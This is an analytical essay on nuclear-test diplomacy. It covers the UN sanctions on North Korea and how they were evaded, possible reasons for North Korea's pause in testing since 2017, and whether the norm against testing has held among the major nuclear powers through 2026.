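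Inspections were again the main difficulty in 2009. The Arms Control Association reported that China accepted a wider inspection system on condition that no state could board a ship on the high seas by force. Under Resolution 1874, inspectors need the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies. If that country refuses, it must send the ship to a port for inspection by the local authorities. Russia said it had insisted on sanctions that would not harm ordinary North Koreans.

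China went further in 2013, when it drafted the resolution jointly with the United States for the first time. NTI reads this as a sign of growing frustration with North Korea. The Bank of China also cut its ties with the country. China and the United States drafted Resolution 2270 together again. Its livelihood exemption probably made it easier for China to accept, since Chinese buyers could keep importing coal. In November 2016 China agreed to cut those imports substantially. It was angry at the time about an American missile-defence system planned for South Korea, so its vote did not reflect general sympathy with American policy.

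In September 2017 the United States asked for a total oil embargo. Chinese officials reportedly feared that this would cause unrest in North Korea that could spill across the border. The United States dropped the demand, and the Council capped supplies of refined petroleum to North Korea and froze supplies of crude oil at their existing level. China and Russia wanted new diplomacy to accompany the sanctions. They proposed that North Korea suspend its tests in return for an end to joint American and South Korean military exercises. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, called the proposal "insulting".

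The motives are best documented for 2006 and 2009, because the ambassadors explained their votes on the record, though diplomats don't always give their real reasons. For the later resolutions, we have to infer the motives mostly from the concessions, which suggest each time that China would support any penalty short of force that it thought the North Korean state could survive. Snyder puts this more harshly, describing North Korea as a "parasite" that lives off China's fear of its collapse.

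### Losses and evasion

The United States government, which had pressed for the sanctions, produced most of the estimates of what they would cost North Korea. It claimed that Resolution 2371 would deprive the country of more than $1 billion a year, though some experts doubted this. It also estimated that about 100,000 North Koreans worked abroad and earned their government more than $500 million a year. These are estimates of the income at risk, and how much of it North Korea actually lost depended on whether other countries enforced the sanctions.

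The UN's panel of experts found in 2017 that many governments were not applying the sanctions. North Korea was still exporting almost all the goods that the Council had banned, often through third countries, and using deception to access foreign banks. Some governments lacked the laws to apply the sanctions at all. The panel concluded that "as the sanctions regime expands, so does the scope of evasion", in a passage Kile quotes.

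That report is good evidence about the earlier sanctions but little evidence about the heaviest ones, because the panel finished it at the beginning of August 2017, before the full ban on coal and the limits on oil. Kile notes reports that living conditions in North Korea got steadily worse that year, but there was also a drought. At the end of the year he saw no sign that the government was prepared to give up its weapons or stop developing them.

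Later evidence suggests that the heavier sanctions were also evaded. In 2019 the panel found that illegal coal exports, some of them to China, had increased significantly and that deliveries of refined petroleum had exceeded the limit. North Korea also earned foreign currency through cyberattacks and cryptocurrency mining. Biersteker blames part of the decline in enforcement on the American refusal to ease the sanctions. China and Russia proposed partial relief in 2019 and 2021. When other permanent members refused, China and Russia openly tolerated violations and committed some of their own. In 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal.

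Of the financial measures against it, North Korea reacted most clearly to one that the United States took outside the UN, before the first test. In September 2005 the United States Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. The bank froze about $25 million, and other banks reduced their dealings with the country for fear of similar treatment. North Korea refused to return to the six-party talks until the United States lifted the measure, and in February 2007 it obtained a promise to release the money as part of a wider agreement. It evidently cared more about access to foreign banks than the sum would suggest. But the pressure also gave it a reason to boycott the talks, and a diplomat in Washington told Kerr that such measures fed suspicions that the United States really wanted to overthrow the North Korean government.

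### Judged by its own demands

The Council asked North Korea to stop testing, abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT. North Korea tested five more times after the first resolution, and the sixth explosion was at least 140 times as powerful as the first. It waited between two and a half and four years before each of the second, third and fourth tests, but carried out the fourth, fifth and sixth within twenty months, from January 2016 to September 2017, when the Council was adding sanctions most quickly.

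The response had one early success. The six-party talks resumed two months after the first test, and in July 2007 North Korea began to shut down and seal its main nuclear facilities under inspection. The sanctions may have helped, but the other countries also offered energy aid, and in 2008 the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. After testing, North Korea obtained concessions it had not secured before, as Pakistan had over its undelivered F-16s. The agreement broke down over how to verify it, and the second test followed in May 2009.

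The Council probably mistimed its penalties. They were lightest in 2006, when North Korea's test had partly failed and the country had enough plutonium for a handful of bombs. By the time the Council seriously restricted coal exports, in late 2016, outside estimates put the arsenal at twelve to twenty bombs. The United States had done the reverse in 1998, when it imposed all its sanctions on India and Pakistan at once and then relaxed them. The Council probably could not have done the same to North Korea, because China was unlikely to accept in 2006 what it resisted in 2016.

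Biersteker is more positive about the middle years, and thinks that pressure from China after 2013 constrained the nuclear and missile programmes without stopping them. He may be right, since nearly three years passed between the third and fourth tests. But almost four years had passed between the second and third, when sanctions were milder. The Council was also addressing other countries. The American ambassador, John Bolton, said in 2006 that Resolution 1718 would warn "other would-be proliferators" of serious repercussions. We can't tell from North Korea's behaviour whether that warning worked.

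North Korea's foreign ministry called the resolution of December 2017 "an act of war" and promised to strengthen the country's nuclear deterrent. Four months later, North Korea declared a halt to nuclear tests.

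## Why has North Korea not tested since 2017?

North Korea's sixth nuclear test, on 3 September 2017, was still its most recent in late November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea's Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour* (2026). No other country is known to have tested in that time. In January 2026 this became the longest period without a nuclear test since 1945, according to a count by Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists in KBS World's *CNN: Längste atomtestfreie Phase seit 1945* (2026). The previous longest ran from Pakistan's last test in 1998 to North Korea's test in 2006.

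### A promise made and withdrawn

Kim Jong-un announced a halt to nuclear tests and intercontinental missile launches at a meeting of the ruling party on 20 April 2018. He said North Korea had finished developing its warheads and no longer needed to test them. He also promised to close the test site at Punggye-ri, in the north-eastern mountains. On 24 May North Korean engineers blew up tunnel entrances there while foreign journalists watched. No independent inspectors attended, so nobody from outside could check how far the damage went. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes the explosions as a "partial demolition".

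Kim made the announcement a week before he met South Korea's president and less than eight weeks before he met President Trump in Singapore. His next summit with Trump, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho, said afterwards that his government had offered to commit in writing to a permanent end to nuclear and long-range missile tests in return for relief from some sanctions. At the end of 2019 Kim told party officials that North Korea no longer had any reason to be bound by the halt. He blamed American sanctions and military exercises, but did not announce a test.

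In early March 2022 workers began to reopen a tunnel the IAEA calls Adit 3. They may have finished digging by May, and that year they also restored the road to another tunnel, Adit 4. North Korea had dug both tunnels before 2018 and never tested in either. It launched an intercontinental missile in March 2022, openly abandoning the missile half of its 2018 halt.

American and South Korean officials then expected a nuclear test within months. In September 2022 South Korea's spy agency told lawmakers that a test was most likely between 16 October, when China's Communist Party opened its congress, and 7 November, the day before the American midterm elections. No test took place, but in mid-November the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the site was still ready (Park, *IAEA: "Signs of Activity Continue at Punggye-ri Tunnel 3"*). In November 2025 South Korean military intelligence told lawmakers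 that North Korea could still test in that tunnel at short notice if Kim decided to (TRT World, *Pyongyang ready to conduct 7th nuclear test, claims Seoul*).

Most of these assessments concerned what North Korea could do, and nothing has shown them to be wrong, but they predicted poorly what Kim would decide. North Korea's own warnings have not been much better predictors. In March 2014 it said it was preparing a test, according to CNN's *North Korea Nuclear Timeline Fast Facts* (2026), but it did not carry one out until January 2016.

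### Is the site the obstacle?

If damage at Punggye-ri explained the pause, we would expect failed repairs, abandoned tunnels or a search for a new site. There is some evidence of damage. The 2017 explosion caused a magnitude 6.3 tremor and visibly deformed the mountain above it. In September 2026 iNews24, a South Korean news site, reported on a study in the journal *Science* by researchers from Pusan National University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a university in Chengdu. They found 1,399 local earthquakes between 2008 and 2025, far more than existing catalogues listed.

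After the earlier tests, the shaking died away quickly. About three weeks after the 2017 test, it began to increase, and the earthquakes were still becoming more frequent and stronger in 2025. They clustered along two faults. Kim Kwang-hee, the lead author, thinks repeated tests damaged the rock and shifted the stresses in it, which helped reactivate the faults.

This may well discourage another explosion as large as the last one, but it doesn't show that North Korea couldn't set off a smaller one in Adit 3. Reopening that tunnel took about three months at most, and in 2024 the IAEA considered the site prepared for a test. In September 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* still expressed concern about the site's "continued preparedness". The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies heavily on satellite images, which cannot show the condition of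 the rock underground. But North Korea now talks most about tactical weapons, which usually have low yields, so a limit on the size of explosions would not stop it from testing the designs it seems to want. The site's condition probably affects what North Korea could test more than whether it tests.

### Had North Korea learned enough?

Kim's explanation in 2018 was that the tests had achieved their purpose. North Korea has since turned from experiments to production, as we would expect if that were true. In 2026 the IAEA identified a second uranium enrichment plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (The Straits Times) reports that the plant has room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium. An annex at another plant, Kangson, apparently began operating in January. By late October builders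 had also finished the outside of an extension to the original Yongbyon plant (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026).

The pause in testing has evidently not stopped North Korea from enlarging its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* cites a March 2026 estimate by the Federation of American Scientists that North Korea had about 60 warheads. In August South Korea's defence minister mentioned private estimates of 80 to 120, which he said he could not officially confirm. Even 60 is at least three times the estimates of late 2016.

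Six tests can be enough for a government that accepts some doubt about its weapons. India has built its arsenal after testing six announced devices, despite the dispute over whether its hydrogen bomb worked. North Korea also has better evidence than India that it can produce a very large explosion.

North Korea keeps showing new weapons, which makes the absence of tests harder to explain. In 2023 its state media published pictures of a small tactical warhead, the Hwasan-31, and claimed it would fit several kinds of missile. It may be a version of the "standardised" warhead that North Korea said it tested in September 2016, but outsiders cannot confirm that. If it is a new design, its makers would have good reason to want a test.

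Kim's explanation also does not account for why North Korea reopened a tunnel in 2022. A government that had finished testing for good would have little reason to do that, except perhaps as insurance or to worry its opponents, since satellites would certainly see the work. North Korea had probably learned enough by 2017 to stop, but something else must explain why it has left a usable tunnel idle for more than four years.

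### Would China object?

There is little public evidence of what Chinese leaders have told Kim about the consequences of a seventh test, though a record of those conversations would settle much of this question. The case that China has deterred him therefore rests on his dependence on China and the timing of his actions.

North Korea still relies on trade with China, and relations are much warmer than they were in 2016 and 2017. Kim visited Beijing in September 2025 and met Xi Jinping again in Pyongyang in June 2026. In October he made a surprise trip across the border to Dandong, according to The Korea Times' *Spy agency says monitoring developments amid speculation* (2026). A nuclear test would force Xi to choose between joining in new penalties, as China did after all six earlier tests, and protecting a government that had done what China always condemned.

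Kim has not always cared about embarrassing Xi. The 2017 test took place on the day China opened a summit of large developing countries in Xiamen. In January 2026 North Korea fired ballistic missiles hours before South Korea's president left for talks in Beijing. The Associated Press, reporting on those launches, questioned how much influence China has over its neighbour.

The 2022 forecast also allows a small check on this explanation. If Kim had only been waiting for the Chinese party congress to end, he could have tested that winter. He didn't, which counts against the idea that the delay was only about timing. A standing Chinese objection would still fit, though it is hard to disprove because it doesn't predict when a test would happen.

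North Korea simultaneously renounced its promises to stop long-range missile launches and nuclear tests, but it has resumed only the missile launches. China's attitude helps explain this difference, which the other explanations handle badly. China has shielded North Korea from new UN penalties for missiles, but Kim cannot be sure that it would do the same after a nuclear explosion near the Chinese border. The evidence is circumstantial, but this is probably the best available explanation for why the pause has lasted.

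### Summits and the Russian alliance

Diplomacy explains the beginning of the halt well. Kim announced it just before his first summits and later offered to make it permanent in exchange for sanctions relief. Diplomacy explains much less after the talks collapsed in 2019. For the next few years North Korea had neither serious negotiations with the United States nor its present alliance with Russia, and it still did not test. It had closed its borders against the pandemic for much of that time, which may have made the government cautious, but the work at Punggye-ri still went ahead in 2022.

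Russia became more important after it invaded Ukraine and needed North Korean ammunition, and later troops. They signed a partnership treaty in June 2024. The European Union has complained that Russian officials now treat North Korea's denuclearisation as a "closed issue", and has warned Russia against transferring nuclear technology to North Korea, though it did not claim that Russia had done so. Such transfers could reduce North Korea's need to test.

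The alliance with Russia might equally make a test safer for Kim, because he now has an ally with a veto on the Security Council. We would want evidence that Russia had asked him not to test, or had rewarded him for waiting, before counting the alliance as a cause of restraint. Without such evidence, the alliance mainly shows that Kim has gained money and protection without needing a test to get attention.

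The possibility of another meeting with Trump is similarly ambiguous. On 1 September 2026, South Korea's spy agency thought a summit could happen at any time but had confirmed no concrete talks (The Korea Times, *S. Korea's spy agency notes possible signs of US-NK dialogue*, 2026). By late November, Kim had ignored several American overtures, according to The Straits Times' *Seoul monitoring signs of possible Kim Jong Un visit to China*.

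Kim has said that he could return to talks if the United States gave up its "hostile policy" and respected North Korea's nuclear status. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) believe he wants recognition so that he can demand an end to UN sanctions. But Kim said in November that North Korea would not seek recognition from anyone (Korea JoongAng Daily's *North's Kim inspects nuclear material sites*). An unused test site might still be worth something to him in a negotiation, as it was in Hanoi, but his behavior does not suggest that he is refraining from tests to get a meeting.

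### The pause outlasted the enforcement

After North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022, the United States proposed the further oil cuts that the Security Council had promised in 2017. China and Russia vetoed the resolution that May, while the other thirteen members voted for it. This was the first veto of a sanctions resolution on North Korea since 2006, and the two countries have continued to block tighter measures.

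In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts on the sanctions. China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It publishes reports on sanctions evasion but has no mandate from the Security Council, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. The governments that take part mostly wanted to enforce the sanctions already. Australia, for example, told the IAEA's board in 2026 that it would "utterly reject" any attempt to normalise North Korea's nuclear programme (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna).

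The sanctions remain legally in force. The United States, Britain or France could veto their repeal, and Russia or China could veto new ones.

Sanctions may have helped to produce the halt. The best evidence is that Kim announced it four months after the Security Council imposed its tightest limits on oil, and asked for sanctions relief at Hanoi. But North Korea had also just carried out its largest test and had its own reasons to negotiate. It is much harder to argue that enforcement has kept the halt in place, because North Korea tested most often while the Council was united and adding penalties quickly, and has not tested since the Council split.

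Sanctions could still deter Kim from testing even if they are poorly enforced now. He may fear that China would respond to a test by enforcing them strictly again, which it could do without a new resolution. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on what China would choose to do, and the UN's weakened sanctions system adds little to the threat. Kim may also hope to have the sanctions lifted one day, and another test would make that less likely.

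### Restraint without acceptance

On 22 September 2026, ministers from the Friends of the CTBT (Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands) said that another North Korean test would be irresponsible and unacceptable. Two days later, North Korea's foreign ministry rejected the statement as "a grave political provocation" and described the country as a responsible nuclear-armed state (The Straits Times' *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests*).

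Other statements that year were just as firm. A party congress in February called North Korea's nuclear status "irreversible" and promised to strengthen the arsenal under a five-year plan. In November Foreign Minister Choe Son Hui denounced the G7's call for denuclearisation (Jooheon Kim, *North Korea’s top diplomat denounces G7 for demanding denuclearization*, 2026). Later that month Kim Jong-un said he would treat any attempt to deny the country's nuclear status as a declaration of war.

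The pause is therefore weak evidence for the testing norm. North Korea is refraining from tests while denying that other states have any right to demand this. India also rejects the CTBT, but it has publicly repeated its promise not to test, whereas North Korea has no such promise in force. The EU acknowledged this when it urged Kim's government to "re-establish" its moratorium.

The norm could still be working indirectly, through China. If Kim holds back because China would object, and China would object partly because it supports a worldwide end to testing, then the norm is part of the reason he has not tested. But China has other reasons to oppose a test, including tremors near its border and the risk that South Korea or Japan would seek nuclear weapons. Better evidence of the norm's influence would be a sign that Kim wanted to test but decided against it because he expected condemnation.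 So far, he has not claimed that other countries' disapproval matters to him.

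## Did the norm hold, and why did the major powers not resume testing?

India, Pakistan and North Korea broke the testing norm on ten days between May 1998 and September 2017. None of the five major nuclear powers has openly tested since July 1996. By most measures the norm survived the newcomers' tests, though it was weakened. The greater danger to it now comes from Russia and the United States. Officials in both countries have repeatedly raised the idea of testing again, nearly always citing a rival among the five as the reason.

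### How scholars judge a broken norm

A single breach doesn't prove that a norm has failed, but scholars of international relations disagree about what would. Bunn expected some realists, who explain state behavior by interests and power, to argue that the norm had made no difference in 1998, because India and Pakistan tested anyway. Constructivists, who study how shared expectations shape state behavior, also look at what governments say. If the violator offers excuses and other governments object, both sides are treating the rule as real.

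Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) use both kinds of evidence in *Things We Lost in the Fire*. They call a norm stable as long as states still describe a breach as a breach and compliance stays fairly high. In their account, a norm erodes when breaches become widespread and nobody calls them breaches.

They also distinguish two kinds of dispute. In a dispute over application, governments argue about whether the rule covers a particular case or what it requires there. These disputes are routine and often clarify the rule. A dispute over validity, about whether the rule deserves to be obeyed at all, is far more damaging. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example is the ban on whaling, whose opponents moved from arguing about how it applied to rejecting its basis. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues later found the same pattern in a larger set of cases in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). They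 add that even disputes over application can weaken a norm if they become permanent.

Panke and Petersohn, whose work Deitelhoff and Zimmermann discuss, think punishment matters more. They argue that a norm starts to erode when states break it and nobody penalises them. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists other measures of a norm's strength, such as its legal standing, and notes that scholars have often reached competing conclusions. Using several measures is safer than relying on one.

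### Tests and ratifications

In the fifty-one years before the CTBT opened for signature, states set off more than 2,000 nuclear tests, or roughly 400 a decade. In the ten years after September 1996 there were four days of testing, all in May 1998. In the next ten years there were five, all North Korean, and in the ten years to September 2026 there was one. (India and Pakistan announced several devices at once, so days of testing are easier to count than explosions.)

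Krepon wrote in 2008 that only one nuclear test had taken place in the decade after India and Pakistan tested, the fewest in any ten-year period since the invention of the bomb. If nobody tests before September 2027, the world will have gone ten years without a nuclear test.

Most of this fall came from the five, which had conducted nearly all the earlier tests. If they had kept testing at even a tenth of the old rate, they would have carried out more than a hundred tests since 1996. Most other states could not have tested anyway, so their restraint is weak evidence about the norm.

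Support for the treaty kept growing after countries defied it. It had 149 signatories in June 1998 and has 188 now. Krepon counted 144 ratifications in 2008, not including the United States or China, and Kommersant now counts 179. Many of the later ratifications came from small countries with no prospect of building a bomb. Russia's was more significant because it came in 2000, after India and Pakistan had tested and the US Senate had rejected the treaty. Neither setback stopped a major nuclear power from accepting a permanent ban. But Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty is still not in force.

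### Excuses and objections

India, Pakistan and North Korea all evidently thought their tests needed explaining. In 1998 India objected to a treaty it considered unequal, but did not argue that states should be free to test, and it soon declared its own moratorium. Pakistan called its decision to test "inevitable". *Fragile Consensus?* (Horschig, 2025), a study of the testing norm for the French institute Ifri, records North Korea's statement that its first test, in 2006, was "entirely attributable to the U.S. nuclear threat, sanctions, and pressure".

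These explanations are easy to give, so they are weak evidence that the three felt bound. The change in North Korea's position is more telling, because it now rejects other states' right to ask it to stop, which comes closer to disputing the norm's validity. India's objection to an unequal treaty might have become a dispute over validity too. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, in recent cases, disputes over how a norm applied turned into disputes over whether it was valid when states saw international institutions as procedurally unfair, which was much of India's complaint about the CTBT negotiations. But India directed that complaint at the treaty and kept to the restraint the treaty requires.

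Other governments called every test a breach, and the Security Council condemned them all. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's measure, the norm is therefore fairly robust.

The United States lifted its sanctions on India and Pakistan within about three years of their 1998 tests, and in 2008 the world's nuclear exporters opened civilian trade to India. If Panke and Petersohn are right that unpunished breaches quickly lead to more breaches, other states should have tested in the years after 1998. Only North Korea did, eight years later, and it was already isolated and heavily sanctioned, so India's treatment was not much of a precedent for it. This is some evidence against their view, though not a strong test of it, because few states had both the means and a reason to follow India.

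### What the tests cost

India and Pakistan had been able to build bombs for years before 1998, but they had kept their programmes ambiguous. Both now have open and growing arsenals, as does North Korea. The norm against testing did not prevent this, but it may have slowed the development of more advanced weapons. India might have shown by now that it has a working hydrogen bomb if it had felt free to keep testing.

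Because the treaty is not in force, its on-site inspections are unavailable, and countries have no agreed way to settle a suspicion that someone has set off an explosion too small for the monitoring stations to identify. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Horschig reports that China has not ratified it because the United States has not.

### The American law that removed its own ban

After India tested in May 1998, no American statute prevented a president from ordering a nuclear test. In 1992 Congress had banned American tests after 30 September 1996, but if any other country tested after that date, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted" (quoted in Bunn). This exception applied to a newcomer's test as much as to a Russian or Chinese one.

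President Clinton did not order a nuclear test. As a signatory, the United States still had a duty not to defeat the CTBT's purpose, but Bunn pointed out that a president could end that duty by deciding not to ratify the treaty, as Ronald Reagan had done with an arms treaty that Jimmy Carter negotiated. Bunn thought that a conservative Republican who became president in 2001 might resume testing.

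A Republican, George W. Bush, did take office that year, and he did not test in his eight years as president. The first Trump administration later announced that it would not seek ratification, according to Kommersant. By Bunn's reasoning, that weakened the remaining legal obligation until the Biden administration reversed the policy. Horschig cites a report that in May 2020 Trump administration officials discussed conducting a test, but they did not carry one out.

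The United States was also able to test. A 2017 government plan estimated that it could carry out a simple test within six to ten months, or a fully instrumented one within two to three years. The country has still refrained from testing through several changes of president, even after the statutory ban ended.

### How the Senate used the 1998 tests

The newcomers' tests did more harm to the treaty in the Senate, where it needed 67 votes, than to the moratorium. In 1998 senators approved the American share of funding to prepare the treaty's monitoring system and other machinery by only 49 votes to 44. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, read this as a sign that they would reject the treaty itself. He called it "an unverifiable treaty overtaken by events", meaning the Indian and Pakistani tests. He implied that if states would test regardless, the treaty offered the United States little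 in return for giving up its own right to test.

For more than a year, Lott and Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, kept the treaty from reaching a vote, while Democrats demanded one. In September 1999 Senator Byron Dorgan threatened to block all other Senate business until the treaty got a vote. He did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, had quietly lined up enough votes to defeat it. Lott then agreed to a vote, which caught the White House unprepared.

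Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote on the test ban treaty. Lott and Helms offered to withdraw the treaty if Clinton asked them to in writing and promised not to bring it up again while he was president. Clinton refused to make that promise. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, short of even a simple majority.

The 1998 tests probably did not decide the result, though they gave opponents a convenient argument for a position most of them already held. Republican presidents and candidates had opposed a complete test ban since Reagan, and Lott also argued that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable. Krepon puts much of the blame on the bitterness between the parties after Clinton's impeachment.

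Rejecting the treaty did not mean that the Senate wanted to start testing. Even after the vote, the United States kept its moratorium.

### The five after North Korea's fifth test

North Korea's test on 9 September 2016 prompted the five to issue a joint statement on 15 September. According to Horschig, they reaffirmed their moratoria and pledged to ratify the CTBT. On 23 September the Security Council adopted Resolution 2310, with Egypt abstaining. It urged the remaining states to ratify the treaty and called on every country to refrain from testing, but it did not invoke Chapter VII.

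The CTBT's twentieth anniversary fell the next day, so the North Korean test was probably not the only reason for either text. Even so, the five took six days to restate their commitment, whereas the Security Council took 82 days to agree on new sanctions against North Korea. Restating an existing moratorium required very little of the five. Keeping the pledge to ratify would have required more, and neither the United States nor China has done so.

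### Why none of the five followed

One likely reason is that the five major powers already had more test data than any newcomer could hope to collect. The United States alone carried out about half of the world's tests. A general halt preserves that lead, and a few explosions in India or North Korea hardly reduce it. If the United States tested again, others probably would too. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts*, a Defense News article, that specialists agreed this would give other countries a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

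This explains American restraint well but Chinese restraint badly. China carried out 45 tests between 1964 and 1996, far fewer than the United States. Horschig thinks China could gain from more tests, which would help it prove new warhead designs and improve the reliability of missiles that carry several warheads. If a shortage of data were enough to make a state test, China should have been the first of the five to resume, but it has neither openly resumed testing nor threatened to.

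The five also developed substitutes for testing. American laboratories assess their warheads with subcritical tests and supercomputer simulations, and Horschig argues that they now assess them better than ever. France built a large simulation programme and dismantled its test facilities. Britain works with France and the United States, and Russia relies on simulations and laboratory experiments. These methods depend partly on records of past explosions, so they work best for the states that tested most.

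Substitutes for testing help to explain why the halt has lasted, but not why it began. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States stopped testing between 1990 and 1992, and the American programme to develop substitutes took shape afterwards because the country's laboratories could no longer test. France offers the most convincing evidence that substitutes helped the halt to last. It dismantled its test facilities, so it must have been confident that it wouldn't need them soon.

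Horschig also mentions cost, and suggests that publicising it could help persuade governments not to test. She cites a 2003 estimate that a single American underground test would cost at least $132 million. That is a small sum for a government that has spent billions on ways to avoid testing. Cost may discourage a test that would bring little benefit, but it can hardly explain why the five have not tested for thirty years.

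Fear of rivals' tests is a stronger explanation. Each of the five would expect its own test to free the others to test, and might end up no safer. This explains China's restraint better than the data does, since anything China learned from testing could come with new American and Russian tests. It also explains why the newcomers' tests had so little effect on the five. A North Korean explosion did not change the balance between Washington, Moscow and Beijing, so it gave none of them a reason to start a new round of testing. In 2008 Krepon wrote that political leaders hesitated either to break the moratorium first or to follow "the lead of an outlier state". He warned that this could change quickly if China, Russia or the United States tested.

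The norm itself is the hardest cause to isolate, because a government that only wanted to keep its rivals from testing would also have good reason to invoke the norm and show that it was complying. The United States has done both. In 2024 Vipin Narang, a senior defence official, said that the country would "uphold the global norm against nuclear explosive testing". In 2023 the agency that maintains American warheads had invited the head of the treaty organisation and outside experts to its Nevada site to show that it was keeping its pledge.

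### Threats to resume, 2020 to 2024

Horschig collected official statements, recommendations and other evidence about nuclear testing from this century. She counts six tests, all North Korean, and at least eleven threats. She labels twelve entries in her tables as threats, but one, a North Korean statement of April 2017, was about missile tests and a possible attack. Of the other eleven, three came from North Korea before its own tests, and eight came from Russia and the United States.

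| Speaker | Date | What the speaker tied it to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed senior American official | May 2020 | Getting Russia and China back to three-way negotiations |
| President Vladimir Putin | February 2023 | An American test |
| Putin | 5 October 2023 | Acting as the United States does |
| Sergei Ryabkov, deputy foreign minister | 10 October 2023 | Alleged American preparations in Nevada |
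| Mikhail Kovalchuk, head of a Russian nuclear research centre | October 2023 | The West's position towards Russia |
| Putin | 2 November 2023 | An American test |
| Andrei Sinitsyn, head of Russia's test site | September 2024 | An order from Moscow |
| Ryabkov | December 2024 | Trump's earlier attitude to the CTBT and to testing |

Seven of the eight refer to the United States, Russia, China or the West, and the eighth, Sinitsyn's, names no foreign country. None of them mentions India, Pakistan or North Korea. The former American officials who recommended testing in 2024 also cited Russia and China. The American, Russian and Chinese responses to North Korean tests in Horschig's tables condemn the test, demand disarmament or discuss penalties, and none suggests testing in return.

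The timing also suggests that North Korea did not prompt the statements. Seven of the eight date from 2023 or 2024, when no newcomer had tested for more than five years. The war in Ukraine and the collapse of arms control between Russia and the United States are much more likely causes. Horschig thinks that Russia's nuclear signals are most severe when its army's advance in Ukraine slows. That is plausible, but seven statements about testing are too few to confirm it.

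The count needs some caution because Horschig gives a president's warning the same weight as a much weaker threat, such as a test site head's remark that his staff could start testing if ordered. She also stresses that most of the Russian statements were conditional. Putin, for example, said that Russia would not resume testing unless the United States did. This threat also gives the United States a reason not to test.

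Putin gave the same reason, parity with the United States, when he revoked Russia's ratification of the CTBT in November 2023. Russia did not withdraw its signature, and the next month it finished its 32 facilities in the International Monitoring System, the second-largest share after the American one. Russia would have had little reason to finish them if it intended to test soon, because the network would detect a test.

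### The American order and Russia's reply

Horschig published her study in April 2025, when the second Trump administration had not officially raised the idea of testing. Its nominee to run the nuclear weapons agency, Brandon Williams, had just told senators that he "would not advise testing". Six months later Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, which he accused of testing in secret.

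Trump's order was confusing from the start. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the arms-control analysts Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. It does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and statements by his vice-president and defence secretary did not settle the question. His energy secretary then said that no nuclear explosions were planned. But Trump repeated the idea of testing several times, and Kommersant judged in September 2026 that the White House's position was still unclear.

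Putin warned that Russia would test if the United States did, and his government told the defence ministry and the state nuclear company to prepare the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya in case it was needed. Ryabkov later said that an American withdrawal from the moratorium would probably set off a "domino effect".

No test has followed so far. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in a speech published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, though he believed it was still exploring its options. The United States did set off conventional explosives in a tunnel. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the aim was to get better at detecting secret nuclear tests abroad.

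Before that experiment, Kommersant suggested that the United States could also use better detectors to justify resuming testing. If they picked up something suspicious, it could claim that it was not the first to test. Kommersant was speculating about American motives, but Trump's own order also rested on the claim that others were already testing, and the Indian commentators who wanted a test in 2025 wanted another country to go first. Even people who want to test seem to think that going first would be politically damaging.

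In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, told Kommersant that Russia would have to respond appropriately if "the US or other states" tested. He probably did not mean newcomers such as North Korea or India, although "other states" could include them. He was responding to the prospect of American testing, and Russia made no such threat after any of North Korea's six tests. After giving his order, Trump accused Pakistan, among others, of secret testing. That is the only clear case of an American or Russian leader using a newcomer to justify new tests, and Trump gave more weight to Russia and China.

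Four days after Ulyanov's warning, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Horschig had suggested that rivals could still agree on a narrower step, a joint statement by the five against testing that left ratification aside.

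In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the dispute between Russia and the United States is still mostly about how the norm applies. Each accuses the other of breaking the moratorium or preparing to, and neither argues that testing should be normal again. Russia still says it supports the treaty's aims. But the dispute has lasted more than three years, and Zimmermann and colleagues warn that a dispute over application can damage a norm if it never ends.

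### What could separate the causes

The evidence best supports a combination of two causes. The five major powers have little technical need to test, and each fears that its own test would set off others. The norm probably strengthens the second cause, because the first state to test would suffer politically. Both causes have discouraged testing since 1996, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

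We would learn more from a test by Russia, China or the United States than we have from all the newcomers' tests. If Russia tested and the United States did not, fear of starting a new round of tests could no longer explain American restraint. The reason would have to be the country's lead in data, its laboratories or the norm itself. If the United States tested in reply, despite having the least to learn, then it had been refraining because it expected others to do the same. It would also matter whether countries such as Britain and France, which have no obvious need to match a Russian test, condemned their ally's reply as firmly as the original test.

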